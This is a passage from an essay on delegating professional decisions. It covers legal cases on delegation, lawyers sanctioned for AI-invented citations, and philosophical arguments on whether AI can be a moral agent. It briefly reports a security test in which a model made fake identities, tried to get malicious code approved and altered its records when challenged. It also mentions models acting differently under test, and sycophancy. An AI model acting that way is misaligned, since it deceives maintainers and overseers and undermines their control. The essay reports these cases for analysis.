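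The trainee can also ask for supervision. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor had put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the blood oxygen readings were misleading and staff gave the baby too much oxygen. The junior had asked a more senior doctor to check the X-ray, and the senior had missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal refused to lower the standard of care for inexperienced doctors, but it found the senior negligent and cleared the junior, who had met his duty by passing a question he was unsure about back to someone better able to answer it. The House of Lords later ordered a retrial on whether the oxygen had caused the baby's blindness.

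### Who may pass a power on

In law, a delegate may not delegate further without permission, a rule known by the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*. A senior doctor may choose a trainee to treat a patient because she knows the trainee's work. If the trainee then passes the patient on to a medical student, the patient will be treated by someone the senior doctor never assessed.

In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a London board with the power to discipline dockers had left suspensions to its port manager. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions were invalid and that the board could not validate them by approving them afterwards. The dockers were entitled to the judgement of a board on which workers and employers both sat, and the board's approval of the manager's decision did not give them that.

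Applied strictly, the maxim would make government unworkable, because statutes give ministers far more decisions than they could make in person. English courts avoid this through the Carltona principle, which comes from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). An official had requisitioned a food company's factory during the Second World War, and the company objected that the people with the legal power to do so had never considered the matter. Lord Greene replied that ministers normally act through their officials and that an official's decision is, constitutionally, the minister's own. The minister must answer to Parliament for that decision, and also for giving important work to anyone too junior to do it competently.

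The official acts as the minister and not in his own name, so strictly speaking this is not delegation, and the minister can't disown the decision. But the minister may have to answer for ten thousand decisions without having read any of them, and a person's application can be refused on his authority without his having considered it.

Some decisions are too serious to delegate. In 2020 Britain's highest court quashed two convictions of Gerry Adams, the former leader of Sinn Féin, for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. A junior minister had considered the order to detain him without trial, and the court held that the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider it personally.

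### Duties that stay, whoever does the work

Some duties are non-delegable, which means their holder stays liable for their performance even when someone else carries them out. Despite the name, the holder may usually delegate the work. The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013).

In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl went with her class to a swimming lesson in Basildon during school hours. She got into difficulties in the water and suffered a severe brain injury. The education authority had bought the services of the swimming teacher and the lifeguard from an independent contractor. An employer's liability for its employees does not ordinarily extend to contractors, so two lower courts threw out the claim that the authority had a non-delegable duty. The Supreme Court unanimously restored the claim before anyone had established whether the teacher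 or the lifeguard had been careless.

Leaving aside cases about hazardous work, Lord Sumption identified five features of the situations in which such a duty arises:

1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who especially depends on the defendant's protection.
2. A relationship that existed before the accident placed her in the defendant's care and gave the defendant a positive duty to protect her.
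3. She has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or through others.
4. The defendant has delegated a function that is an integral part of that duty, together with the care or control of her that goes with it.
5. The delegate was negligent in performing that very function.

Lady Hale, in the same case, imagined three girls hurt in badly run swimming lessons. One attends an expensive private school, the second a state school with its own swimming staff, and the third a state school that uses a contractor. Under the old rules, the first could sue her school for breach of contract and the second could sue hers as the staff's employer, but the third could not sue her school. All three had to attend school and follow instructions there, and none had a say in who taught them to swim. Lady Hale doubted that ordinary people would see why the third should be worse off. The school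 had undertaken to teach her, and choosing apparently competent people to do so was not enough to fulfil that responsibility.

This is stricter than the General Medical Council's approach, under which a senior doctor who chooses, instructs and supervises well has done her part. The two are compatible because the Council is concerned with culpability and a court in a case like Woodland is concerned with liability, which can exist without culpability. Similarly, if you promise to drive a friend to the airport and send your reliable brother, who oversleeps, you are hardly to blame, but you still owe your friend an apology and perhaps the taxi fare.

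In one of the older cases Lord Sumption reviewed, decided by the House of Lords in 1883, a builder had damaged the wall between two houses. The owner who hired him could make him agree to bear the cost of any damage, but remained liable to the neighbour. By the same reasoning, a hospital and a software company can agree on who pays for a mistake without changing what the hospital owes its patient. In a coal-mining case from the 1930s, which Lord Sumption also reviewed, Lord Macmillan said that an owner without technical training must leave technical management to someone qualified, but still keeps the duty. A delegate's greater skill is therefore a good reason to delegate a task, but the person who delegates it remains responsible for it.

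The legal scholar Glanville Williams objected in 1956 that only the person at fault should be liable, and pointed out that contractors were often richer than the people who hired them. Lady Hale answered that large organisations now outsource work to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. Her answer is convincing for swimming teachers but less so when a small clinic buys software from one of the world's richest companies, although the patient there is no better able to find out who was at fault.

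Lord Sumption worried that the exception would displace the rule, so he limited it to functions that the defendant had undertaken to perform, not merely to arrange. For example, an education authority that only had to arrange transport was not liable for a taxi firm's carelessness. This limit lets delegators reduce their duty by promising less. A clinic that undertakes to treat infections may be liable for whoever treats them on its behalf, but one that only refers people to an outside prescribing service may not be, and patients will probably not notice which kind of clinic they are using.

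The fifth feature raises a different problem when the delegate is software. It is doubtful that a program can be negligent in the way a swimming teacher can, so a claimant would probably have to show that the people who made, bought or configured it were negligent.

### Lawyers who sign what a machine invented

Courts have already had to decide what duties professionals have when they rely on software that generates false information. Since 2023, many lawyers have filed documents citing nonexistent judgments, often generated by an AI system. In *Mata v Avianca*, an early American case, the judge ordered a lawyer to produce the decisions he had cited. The lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise them, and it generated text for the fictitious cases.

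The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states have adopted in some form, applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Those duties include competence, honesty towards courts and supervision of work by non-lawyers. How thoroughly a lawyer has to check the output depends on the tool and the task, but she may not leave her professional judgement to the software. Managing lawyers have to set policies for its use, and supervisors have to make sure their staff follow them.

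The English High Court reached much the same position in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Lawyers who rely on AI research, whether their own or someone else's, must check it against authoritative sources before they use it. The court considered relying on such research no different from relying on the work of a trainee solicitor or pupil barrister.

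The case involved a chain of human delegates. A law centre had instructed a pupil barrister to draft a homeless man's claim for accommodation, and she cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI. The High Court did not decide whether she had, but it concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or lied about using AI, and it referred her to her regulator. It also wanted the regulator to examine whether her chambers had supervised her properly and whether they had given her work beyond her competence.

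The law centre's solicitor had never checked barristers' citations. When the other side wrote that the cases could not be found, the barrister drafted an evasive reply, and he approved it on condition that "me" and "I" became "we". The court referred him to his regulator as well, over his response to this warning and what he had done to satisfy himself that the barrister was competent. It cleared the paralegal who sent the reply. She had done as her supervisor told her. MacIntyre's railwayman also pleaded that he had followed instructions, but he had stopped asking questions, while she had asked the barrister for copies of the cases three times and passed everything on to her supervisor.

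In a second case that the High Court heard at the same time, a solicitor relied on his client for legal research, the reverse of the usual delegation. The client, who was suing for £89.4 million, had used AI tools, and the solicitor put the research before a judge without checking it. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one invented decision bore the name of the judge dealing with the matter. The client took the blame and tried to absolve his solicitor, but the court held that checking was the lawyer's job. It did not refer another barrister, who had seen the material and advised against the application, partly because he had not put the material before the court.

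The duty thus belongs to whoever presents a document to the court, even if someone else wrote it. This makes sense because judges cannot check everything they read and rely on lawyers to have done so. A signature would be useless to them if it meant only that the lawyer trusted her source.

Rulings in 2026 applied this to lawyers who pleaded that they did not know enough. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck off a foreign lawyer practising in England who had used AI to draft his defence to another charge, as Rose (2026) reports in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*. He said he was used to being supervised and lacked the expertise to verify the output. When the regulator pointed out the errors, he used AI to write his reply, which contained more errors. The tribunal would have struck him off for this alone, although he also had a criminal conviction for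 employing someone with no right to work.

In September the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. He had given ChatGPT the transcript of a murder trial, expecting "a bulletproof summary", but his brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. His client, who was serving a life sentence, could hardly have checked the brief.

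Penalties vary more than the duty does. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules over invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Having little time did not excuse him from his duty, but it plausibly made him less culpable. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a much harsher outcome in New York, where a judge ended a case over false citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed them.

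A breach does not depend on harm either. Rose (2026) writes in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the High Court called it "unsatisfactory" when the Crown Prosecution Service again cited a fictitious case, even though the citation did not affect the outcome.

Sanctions have not ended the problem. When the barrister Matthew Lee began tracking British cases in early 2025, he knew of two or three and expected better technology to make them rare. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected cases. About 64 per cent involve people representing themselves, and 18 per cent involve lawyers or their firms. These figures do not show which group errs more often, because nobody knows how many people in each group use AI without mishap.

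The comparison with trainees fairly describes the lawyer's duty, but not how she can fulfil it. A supervisor who doubts a citation can ask the trainee where it came from, and a trainee who made it up will probably struggle to answer. One British tribunal suggested telling an AI tool not to answer if it was unsure. The High Court did not think this materially reduced the risk, and insisted that lawyers check the output against an authoritative source.

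### Rules as an older kind of delegate

Professionals were delegating decisions to things other than people, such as binding rules, long before they had software. People who write a binding rule choose in advance for cases they will never see, and they leave little choice to whoever applies it later.

Until the 1980s, American federal judges could impose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and similar offenders received very different terms. Congress set up the US Sentencing Commission to change this, and its guidelines took effect in 1987. They centre on a table with 43 levels of seriousness and six categories of criminal history. A judge established the facts, worked out the two scores and read off a range in months. She could depart from it only in limited circumstances, chiefly where the case had features the Commission had not adequately considered.

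The judge still pronounced the sentence and gave reasons for it, but the Sentencing Commission had already decided much of it. In *Fear of Judging* (1998), the law professor Kate Stith and the federal judge José Cabranes argued that the Commission's guidelines had replaced moral judgement about the defendant with calculation.

A jury convicted Freddie Booker on evidence that he had 92.5 grams of crack cocaine, for which the federal sentencing guidelines allowed at most 21 years and 10 months. The judge then found it more likely than not that he had dealt in another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the minimum to 30 years, and the judge imposed that sentence. In *United States v Booker* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that increasing his sentence in this way violated his right to a jury trial, and it made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate and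 consider the range, but they may impose a different sentence if they explain why.

Judges may also reject the policy behind a sentencing guideline. The guidelines used to treat a gram of crack as equal to a hundred grams of powder cocaine. Derrick Kimbrough's range therefore started at 19 years, when for powder it would have been between eight and nine. His judge thought the result unjust and gave him 15 years, the least the statutes allowed, and the US Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2007. Before Booker, a judge who thought the ratio was wrong generally had to apply it anyway.

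This freedom made a defendant's sentence depend more on which judge heard his case. The legal scholar Crystal Yang found that differences between judges in the same courthouse roughly doubled after the guidelines became advisory. A defence lawyer can also read a published table beforehand, and the Commission can correct it for everyone at once, neither of which is possible with a judge's temperament. But applying a table leaves no room for an argument that nobody considered when writing it, so Kimbrough needed a person with the authority to listen to him.

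### A delegate who can refuse

A trainee is a second moral agent. If the senior doctor tells her to give penicillin and she has read the letter, she can refuse. If the instruction merely seems odd, she can object or ask for a reason. The patient then has two people looking out for him, and the second may notice what the first missed.

Human delegates often fail to refuse harmful instructions. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment in which an unknown "doctor" telephoned nurses on hospital wards and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on the bottle of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 were about to do so when the researchers stopped them. Rank and Jacobson (1977) repeated the test with a drug the nurses knew, Valium, and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. The capacity to refuse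 seems to protect patients mainly when delegates know the work and have someone to consult. This is a good reason for seniors to explain their instructions and welcome questions.

Software can also block an order, and a working allergy check will do so more reliably than a nervous trainee. But the kind of objection that matters here requires understanding what is wrong with the order, and whether a machine can object in that way depends on whether it can be a moral agent.

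The trainee can also deserve blame. She can admit that she should have opened the letter, apologise to the man and, if the failure was serious enough, lose her licence. She bears a share of the blame because she could have done better. If a machine cannot bear such a share, it falls on the people around the machine or on nobody. In the citation cases, the courts have put it on the lawyer who signed, which is fair when she could have looked the case up in a few minutes. A doctor who has no way to check a machine's prediction at the bedside is in a much worse position to accept the blame.

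## Whether a machine can be a moral agent

If the clinic's prescribing system could deserve blame as a trainee can, leaving a decision to it would be much like leaving the decision to the trainee. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two views among philosophers on whether AI systems could be moral agents. Some think they could in principle, if their organisation were complex enough. Others think current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding, intentions or the ability to act for reasons. These sceptics disagree about what is missing, so a machine that satisfied one of them might not satisfy another.

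### Agency without a mind

The best-known argument in favour of machines comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. It has three premises:

1. Anything interactive, autonomous and adaptable is an agent. It responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes.
2. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil.
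3. Some software meets both conditions.

It follows that software can be a moral agent without free will, feelings or a mind. Whether it meets the first condition depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to look at. A doctor who sees the clinic's system change its recommendations as patients' results come in may class it as adaptable, while an engineer reading the code sees a fixed procedure that updates some numbers. An agent is morally good if all its actions stay within a set limit, and evil if any of them crosses it. If the limit is that no patient with a penicillin allergy gets penicillin, a single order of amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin, for such a patient makes the system evil.

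That sounds odd because people normally call someone evil to blame them. Floridi and Sanders avoid this by separating accountability from responsibility. In their view, an agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome, but responsible only if it also had the right intentional states. The philosopher Carissa Véliz rejects the separation, arguing in *Moral zombies* (2021) that anyone who identifies something as a moral agent is already treating it as a fit target for praise or blame. Floridi and Sanders also propose penalties for misbehaving software, which are to monitor and modify it, disconnect it or delete it. Schmitz and Bryson object that these are ordinary cybersecurity measures, and that people don't attribute responsibility to a fly by swatting it.

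Floridi and Sanders can answer that they never meant to punish anything. They wanted a way to identify which part of a system did harm and needs correcting, without first settling whether it has a mind. This is useful, but their conclusion is more modest than it sounds, because their "accountability" is close to causal responsibility and doesn't include the duty to give reasons. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that several authors use "artificial moral agent" in a similarly undemanding sense that raises no questions about responsibility or rights.

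Floridi still claims that AI has agency, and he has become more emphatic that it lacks a mind. In 2025 he described AI as a new form of agency rather than a new form of intelligence. The abstract of a lecture on the same theme, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes systems that solve problems and have serious consequences "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning". Schmitz and Bryson cite his 2025 work to support the view that only people can take responsibility, and that they must. His position gives a doctor no grounds for sharing blame with the system that prescribed a treatment.

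### Whose intentions?

In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson argues that computers are not moral agents, because a moral agent's behaviour must come from its own intention to act and a computer has only the intentions that designers and users have put into it. However, she does not think computers are neutral. A prescribing system that skips scanned letters, for example, applies somebody's decision about what counts as part of the record in every clinic that buys it.

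Machines that learn make the second premise harder to defend. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and made moves that nobody had taught it. Its developers found that it played better with less human input. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) gives a more worrying example from a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created several fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It is hard to argue that anyone who built or tested the model intended those steps.

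Johnson's defenders can reply that people still set the goal. Chai and Railton agree that people mostly do, while the systems work out intermediate goals and plans. But a hospital could tell a trainee to shorten its waiting list, and she could do it by deleting patients from the list. Her goal also came from someone else, yet she certainly intended the deletions. Any difference between her and the machine must lie in how each relates to its goal.

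Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that responsibility requires commitments that an agent recognises as its own, and that such commitments require thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading of 22 degrees is about the temperature only for the people who read it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models. They generate text by repeatedly drawing the next word fragment at random from a set of weighted options, and he thinks this randomness is not choice. He says the same of "reasoning" models, which may generate several lines of argument and select one by its likelihood, its consistency or an external score.

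Keshet is right that randomness doesn't make an agent more of an author of its choices. A doctor who tossed a coin between two antibiotics would be no more the author of the prescription than one who thought about it. But a description of how words are drawn from probabilities can't show that a system has no commitments, because a description of nerve cells firing would leave out the doctor's commitments too. Keshet's claim that sampling plays no part in training is out of date, since developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts at a task and changes according to how well they score. The model's behaviour therefore comes from more than the statistics of other people's sentences, though this doesn't show that its words mean anything to it.

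The most demanding sceptics require an agent to be something like a living thing. As Fourie reports, Barandiaran and Almendros concluded in 2025 that language models are not agents at all, because an agent must maintain its own boundaries and take its standards from what it needs to keep existing. A prescribing system, for example, is not harmed when it recommends the wrong drug.

### The argument from feeling

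Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent, and thinks that algorithms resemble it in some respects. Her argument has four premises:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Nobody can act for a moral reason unless something matters to her.
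3. Nothing can matter to a being that feels neither pleasure nor pain.
4. There is not enough evidence to think that algorithms feel anything.

Véliz imagines a woman asking a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. If the zombie has never felt pain, it is unclear whether it moves for the reason the woman gave. Véliz says an unfeeling machine's "values" would be items on a list with numbers attached. She does not require an agent to have felt every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

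Véliz gives two replies to the obvious objection that a machine which behaved like a moral agent in every way would be one. The first is that rules can only approximate morality, so a program with the rule never to make people cry would not vaccinate children. That was a fair criticism of much software in 2021, but today's language models do not work from lists of exceptions and can easily explain why a child should be vaccinated even if it makes them cry. Her second reply is that treating machines as moral agents would let the people behind them escape blame. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, likewise see a possible incentive to persuade the public that AI models are agents, because it can move blame away from companies and developers. This is a good reason to be careful about calling machines agents, but it cannot show that no machine is a moral agent.

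The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. Véliz supports it with the example of psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and able to discuss moral arguments but feel no guilt or sympathy and, in her view, cannot appreciate morality. The example supports the premise less than it seems to. Courts do not generally excuse psychopaths, so either the courts are wrong or a person can be responsible without moral emotions. Psychopaths also feel pleasure and pain, so if they fall short as moral agents, it is because they lack concern for others. The example leaves open whether such concern requires feeling.

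### The argument from the right reasons

In a 2015 article on autonomous weapons, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that even a machine that always chose correctly could not act for the right reasons. Acting for a reason takes beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to see something as a reason, and they think machines have neither. To illustrate why this matters, they imagine a racist who joins the army when his country is justly defending itself. He obeys the laws of war and kills only enemy soldiers, but he fights because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. His conduct is correct but still seems morally defective, which suggests that reasons matter as well as results.

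However, the soldier acts for a terrible reason, while the machine, on this account, acts for no reason. Someone could find hatred disturbing and still be content with an allergy check that has no motives.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, challenge the other half of the argument, the claim that a machine without feelings could not act for the right reasons. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that citizens must be able to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in line with them. In their reading, the difference mattered to him because a society can't depend on people who comply only while it suits them. They argue that what counts is whether someone keeps to a principle even when breaking it would benefit them, and that an AI without feelings could do this too. Researchers could even check this more thoroughly in an AI than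 in a person, by running the same system many times, with and without an interest in breaking the principle, and by looking inside it for signs of what drives its choices. They add that Kant thought people can't be certain of their own motives, so it would be unfair to demand certainty about a machine's.

This is the best answer available to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, but it does not distinguish how reliably an agent behaves well from why it does so. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest, as one mechanism, software that monitors an AI agent and blocks actions that break its principles. A prisoner with a guard beside him is also very unlikely to steal, but nobody would call him honest for that reason. Training that changes the system's own dispositions is a better candidate. Those dispositions are difficult to test because, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge, a sophisticated system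 may recognise a test and behave differently. They do not think any current system has the capacities they describe, and they expect developers would have to build them in deliberately.

### The argument from punishment

Writing about autonomous weapons in 2007, Robert Sparrow argued that holding someone responsible means treating her as a fit target for punishment. In his view, punishment must make its target suffer, and a machine cannot suffer. In *Artificial agency, consciousness and the criteria for moral agency*, Kenneth Himma likewise argues that praise and censure make sense only for beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. Véliz calls locking a robot in a cell "mere staging", since losing freedom punishes only those who value it.

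Schmitz and Bryson make a version of this argument that does not depend on consciousness. Institutions hold people to account by rewarding and penalising them, which works because people have a permanent aversion to losing their liberty, their rank or years of their lives. Engineers could easily build software that responds to penalties, but a developer, an operator or an intruder could just as easily remove the response or delete the memory of the penalty. Institutions therefore cannot reliably hold software to account.

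But a person can deserve blame even when no penalty would affect them. A dying doctor who knowingly gives a patient the wrong drug is still to blame, though she may have nothing left to fear from a court or a regulator. Schmitz and Bryson can reply that they define moral agents as the beings a society should hold to account in order to maintain or improve itself. Their argument is strong on that definition, but it concerns who can usefully take part in an institution. It leaves open whether a machine could be culpable in the way the doctor is.

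Schmitz and Bryson would keep even a machine whose motivation nobody could remove out of public office, because people can hold one another in check only when they have similar motives and roughly similar power, and because an office needs a variety of judgement. These are good reasons not to appoint such a machine, but they are not enough to support the broader claim that nobody can ever rationally treat a digital system as a moral agent.

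Their practical warning is easier to accept. They call a responsibility gap an "ethics sink" when people hide it by blaming something that cannot be held responsible. If the clinic told the man in intensive care that the system had made an error and its maker had since retrained it, he might think someone had taken responsibility for what happened to him.

### Companies as a precedent

People already blame some agents that have no bodies or feelings. A journalist may write that a drug company lied about side effects, and mean the company rather than any one employee. Fourie traces the modern argument to the philosopher Peter French, who wrote in 1979 that a corporation has an internal decision structure. This structure consists of an organisational chart and decision-making rules, and it turns the acts of many individuals into a decision of the corporation.

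Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more exact account in a 2011 book. One of their main arguments uses a voting puzzle. Suppose three doctors must decide whether their clinic should buy a prescribing system. They agree to buy it only if it is accurate and their staff can check its output.

| | Is it accurate? | Can staff check it? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
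| Second doctor | Yes | No | No |
| Third doctor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three doctors vote on both conditions and on the purchase, their committee will hold that the system meets both conditions but that the clinic should not buy it, which is inconsistent. If they vote only on the conditions and accept what follows, the committee will buy a system that two of its three members think it should reject. To be consistent, a group may therefore have to hold a view that most of its members do not. List and Pettit take this as evidence that a group's attitudes can be more than the sum of its members' attitudes.

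Manuel Velasquez is French's main critic. According to Fourie, he objects that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, and that only they have minds that can hold intentions. People can speak as if a company intended something, as they often do in law, but this is a convenient way of talking. The committee's odd result does not refute him, because three people still cast the votes and could have chosen another procedure after seeing the table.

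In 2021 List extended the theory to AI. He defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has motivational states about how it would like them to be, and can act on both. Companies and computers can both qualify. A moral agent must also make judgements about right and wrong and act on them. List tentatively concludes that some AI systems might one day bear responsibility as companies do. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if their makers have engineered them to function as moral agents, or if there is an arrangement to transfer liability to someone else.

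The comparison depends on whether a company could be a moral agent without its people. In practice, a company relies on them for everything the sceptics think machines lack. Its managers can understand why hiding side effects is wrong and be ashamed of doing it, and its owners lose money when a court fines it. An AI system has makers and users, but they are not parts of it the way managers are parts of a company.

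If an insurer replaced the staff of its approvals department with software, one person at a time, and kept every rule, French's decision structure would survive, and List could still call the department an agent. But once the last employee had left, nobody in the department could feel or understand a patient's protest about a refused operation. To that extent Velasquez seems right about blame, even if List is right about agency. The patient could still complain to the insurer's directors, and that complaint would be about their decision to automate.

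Fourie separates legal agency from moral agency, and points out that legislatures have long let corporations own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in their own names. Legislatures could do something similar for AI systems without deciding whether the systems are moral agents. But legal agency does not imply moral agency, so the legal status of companies is poor evidence that a machine could deserve blame.

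### What language models add

Most of these arguments are older than the language models of 2025 and 2026, which give reasons for their answers, refuse some requests and revise what they have said. Véliz wrote in 2021 that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. But if a user now tells a model that has recommended amoxicillin that the patient's face once swelled up after penicillin, the model will normally recommend something else and explain why. This outward behaviour comes close to passing Fischer and Ravizza's two tests, which are whether an agent regularly recognises reasons and whether it can act on them. It does not show that the model meets their further condition of having come to see itself as a fair target for other people's moral reactions.

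Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always cause the action it chooses, and other research that identifies when it does by examining the model's internals. People misreport their motives too, so this does not disqualify models from being moral agents. But a fluent explanation is weak evidence that a model acted for a reason, so Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's question will have to be answered partly by examining models' internals.

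*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "facsimile problem" for the same difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) mentions studies in which people rated models' moral responses as more thoughtful or trustworthy than human ones. It also objects that tests commonly examine which action a model judges right but not how it reasons. A model could pass such a test by reproducing memorised answers.

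The first of these two papers describes a further problem, which is that a model can argue from several incompatible moral positions and may have no stable position of its own. A barrister can argue either side too, but she presumably has a view of her own. A model can criticise the clinic's rules, as MacIntyre would expect a moral agent to do, and then defend them just as well for the next person who asks.

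A model that refuses to write a dangerous prescription protects the patient, whatever the reason for the refusal. But the refusal may have come from a separate filter, and models also carry out some dishonest instructions that most people would refuse. Willingness to revise an answer can also be a fault. Chai and Railton recall that OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that had become sycophantic. A model that stops recommending penicillin when told of an allergy is responding to a reason only if it would not also stop because the user sounded annoyed.

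Chai and Railton treat agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees, including representing the world, having goals, planning, learning and working without outside control. Current AI agents have these capacities to a considerable degree, but Chai and Railton say that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and emotion, and so only simulate traits such as supportiveness. Jen Semler took a more generous view in 2024, arguing that AI systems may be able to understand moral concepts and respond to moral reasons.

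Language models easily meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria for moral agency, at least when they have memory and can adjust to what happens. They also make it harder to claim that no machine responds to reasons. But they barely weaken the arguments from feeling and punishment. A model trained on human writing would produce convincing expressions of remorse whether or not it felt any, and its owner can still delete whatever made it careful.

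### Acting well, deserving blame and relieving others of it

According to Brey (2014), definitions of a moral agent tend to include moral reasoning, responsibility, and other people's expectation that the agent will meet moral standards. A competent adult usually meets all three criteria, but a machine may meet only some of them, so it helps to ask separately whether the clinic's system meets each one.

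One question is whether a machine can act morally well. In some cases it can, if acting well means reliably doing what a good doctor would do for the patient. A system that read scanned letters, for example, would have served the man with the allergy better than his doctor did. But if acting well also requires doing this because the patient's welfare matters, there is no good evidence that any current system acts for that reason.

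Another question is whether anyone could fairly blame a machine. Even writers who are open to artificial moral agents don't think this is true of today's machines. Floridi leaves responsibility with people, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that current systems fall short of the capacities they have in mind. It would be rash to rule out a future machine that deserves blame, because the strongest arguments against the possibility rest on disputed views about feeling or on facts about design that engineers might change.

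The last question, whether the machine can relieve the doctor of blame, does not depend on the other two. If her hospital has thoroughly tested an automatic allergy check and it fails without warning, she may not be culpable at all for relying on it, although nobody thinks the check is a moral agent. A trainee is certainly a moral agent, yet a senior doctor who supervises the trainee badly is still to blame. In both cases the doctor's culpability depends on what she knew about her delegate and how much control she kept. If the prescribing system were a moral agent, it could also be blamed for the amoxicillin, but the doctor would still have to explain why she had not opened the letter.

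## Whether a professional and a machine can share a decision

People who work with capable software often feel that they and the software made a decision together. If a doctor and a prescribing system chose amoxicillin together, she might be responsible for only part of the choice. That depends on what "together" means, and most philosophical accounts of shared decisions don't reduce her responsibility much.

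### Taking a walk together

Two strangers who happen to walk side by side down a street are not taking a walk together. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's account to explain the difference. On that account, Anna and Ben share an intention to take a walk if they meet three conditions:

1. Anna intends that they take a walk, and Ben intends that they take a walk.
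2. Each intends that they do it because of both intentions, and by way of plans that fit together. If Anna wants to see the river and Ben wants to be home by six, some route has to allow both.
3. All of this is common knowledge. Each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

A surgeon and an anaesthetist normally meet these conditions when they operate. Köhler argues that a machine can do its job without meeting even the first condition. The passenger in a self-driving car intends to use the car to get home, and the car, if it intends anything, intends to reach an address. Neither has to intend that the two of them drive home together. Likewise, the prescribing system can choose a drug without intending that it and the doctor treat the man together.

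Other accounts of shared intention make it even harder to include machines. Margaret Gilbert thinks that people who share an intention owe it to each other to do their parts, and only a moral agent can owe anybody anything. For John Searle, the capacity to intend something as a "we" is a basic biological fact, which rules out computers.

Köhler's argument shows that a supervised machine need not be a partner, but it leaves open whether some machine could be one. He grants that a system has an intention if one of its internal states functions as an intention. On that view, an AI agent that drafts a treatment plan, revises its own steps when the doctor changes hers and keeps track of what the two have settled comes much closer to meeting Bratman's three conditions than a car does. But even if the agent met them all, the doctor might still bear all the blame.

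### The child and the dog

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The robbery was the adult's idea, but the child holds the gun and does most of the work while the adult watches, ready to give orders if necessary. Clearly, they are robbing the bank together and the adult is the one to blame.

Nyholm thinks self-driving cars and military robots are in the child's position. They pursue goals and follow rules, but other people set the goals, supervise the work and can stop it. He calls this collaboration and concludes that the people involved are responsible even when the machine does most of the work. On this view, a doctor is no less responsible for a clinical decision because a system contributed to it.

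It does leave open how much responsibility she bears compared with other people. Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best monitor it and who broadly understands how it works. In the clinic, some of the answers point to the doctor and others to the maker. The doctor can refuse the order and is the only one who can see the patient. The maker decided how the system chooses between drugs, and can see its errors across hundreds of clinics. Nyholm leaves such cases unsettled. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that worries about responsibility gaps are therefore still justified where several people are involved but are not obviously working together.

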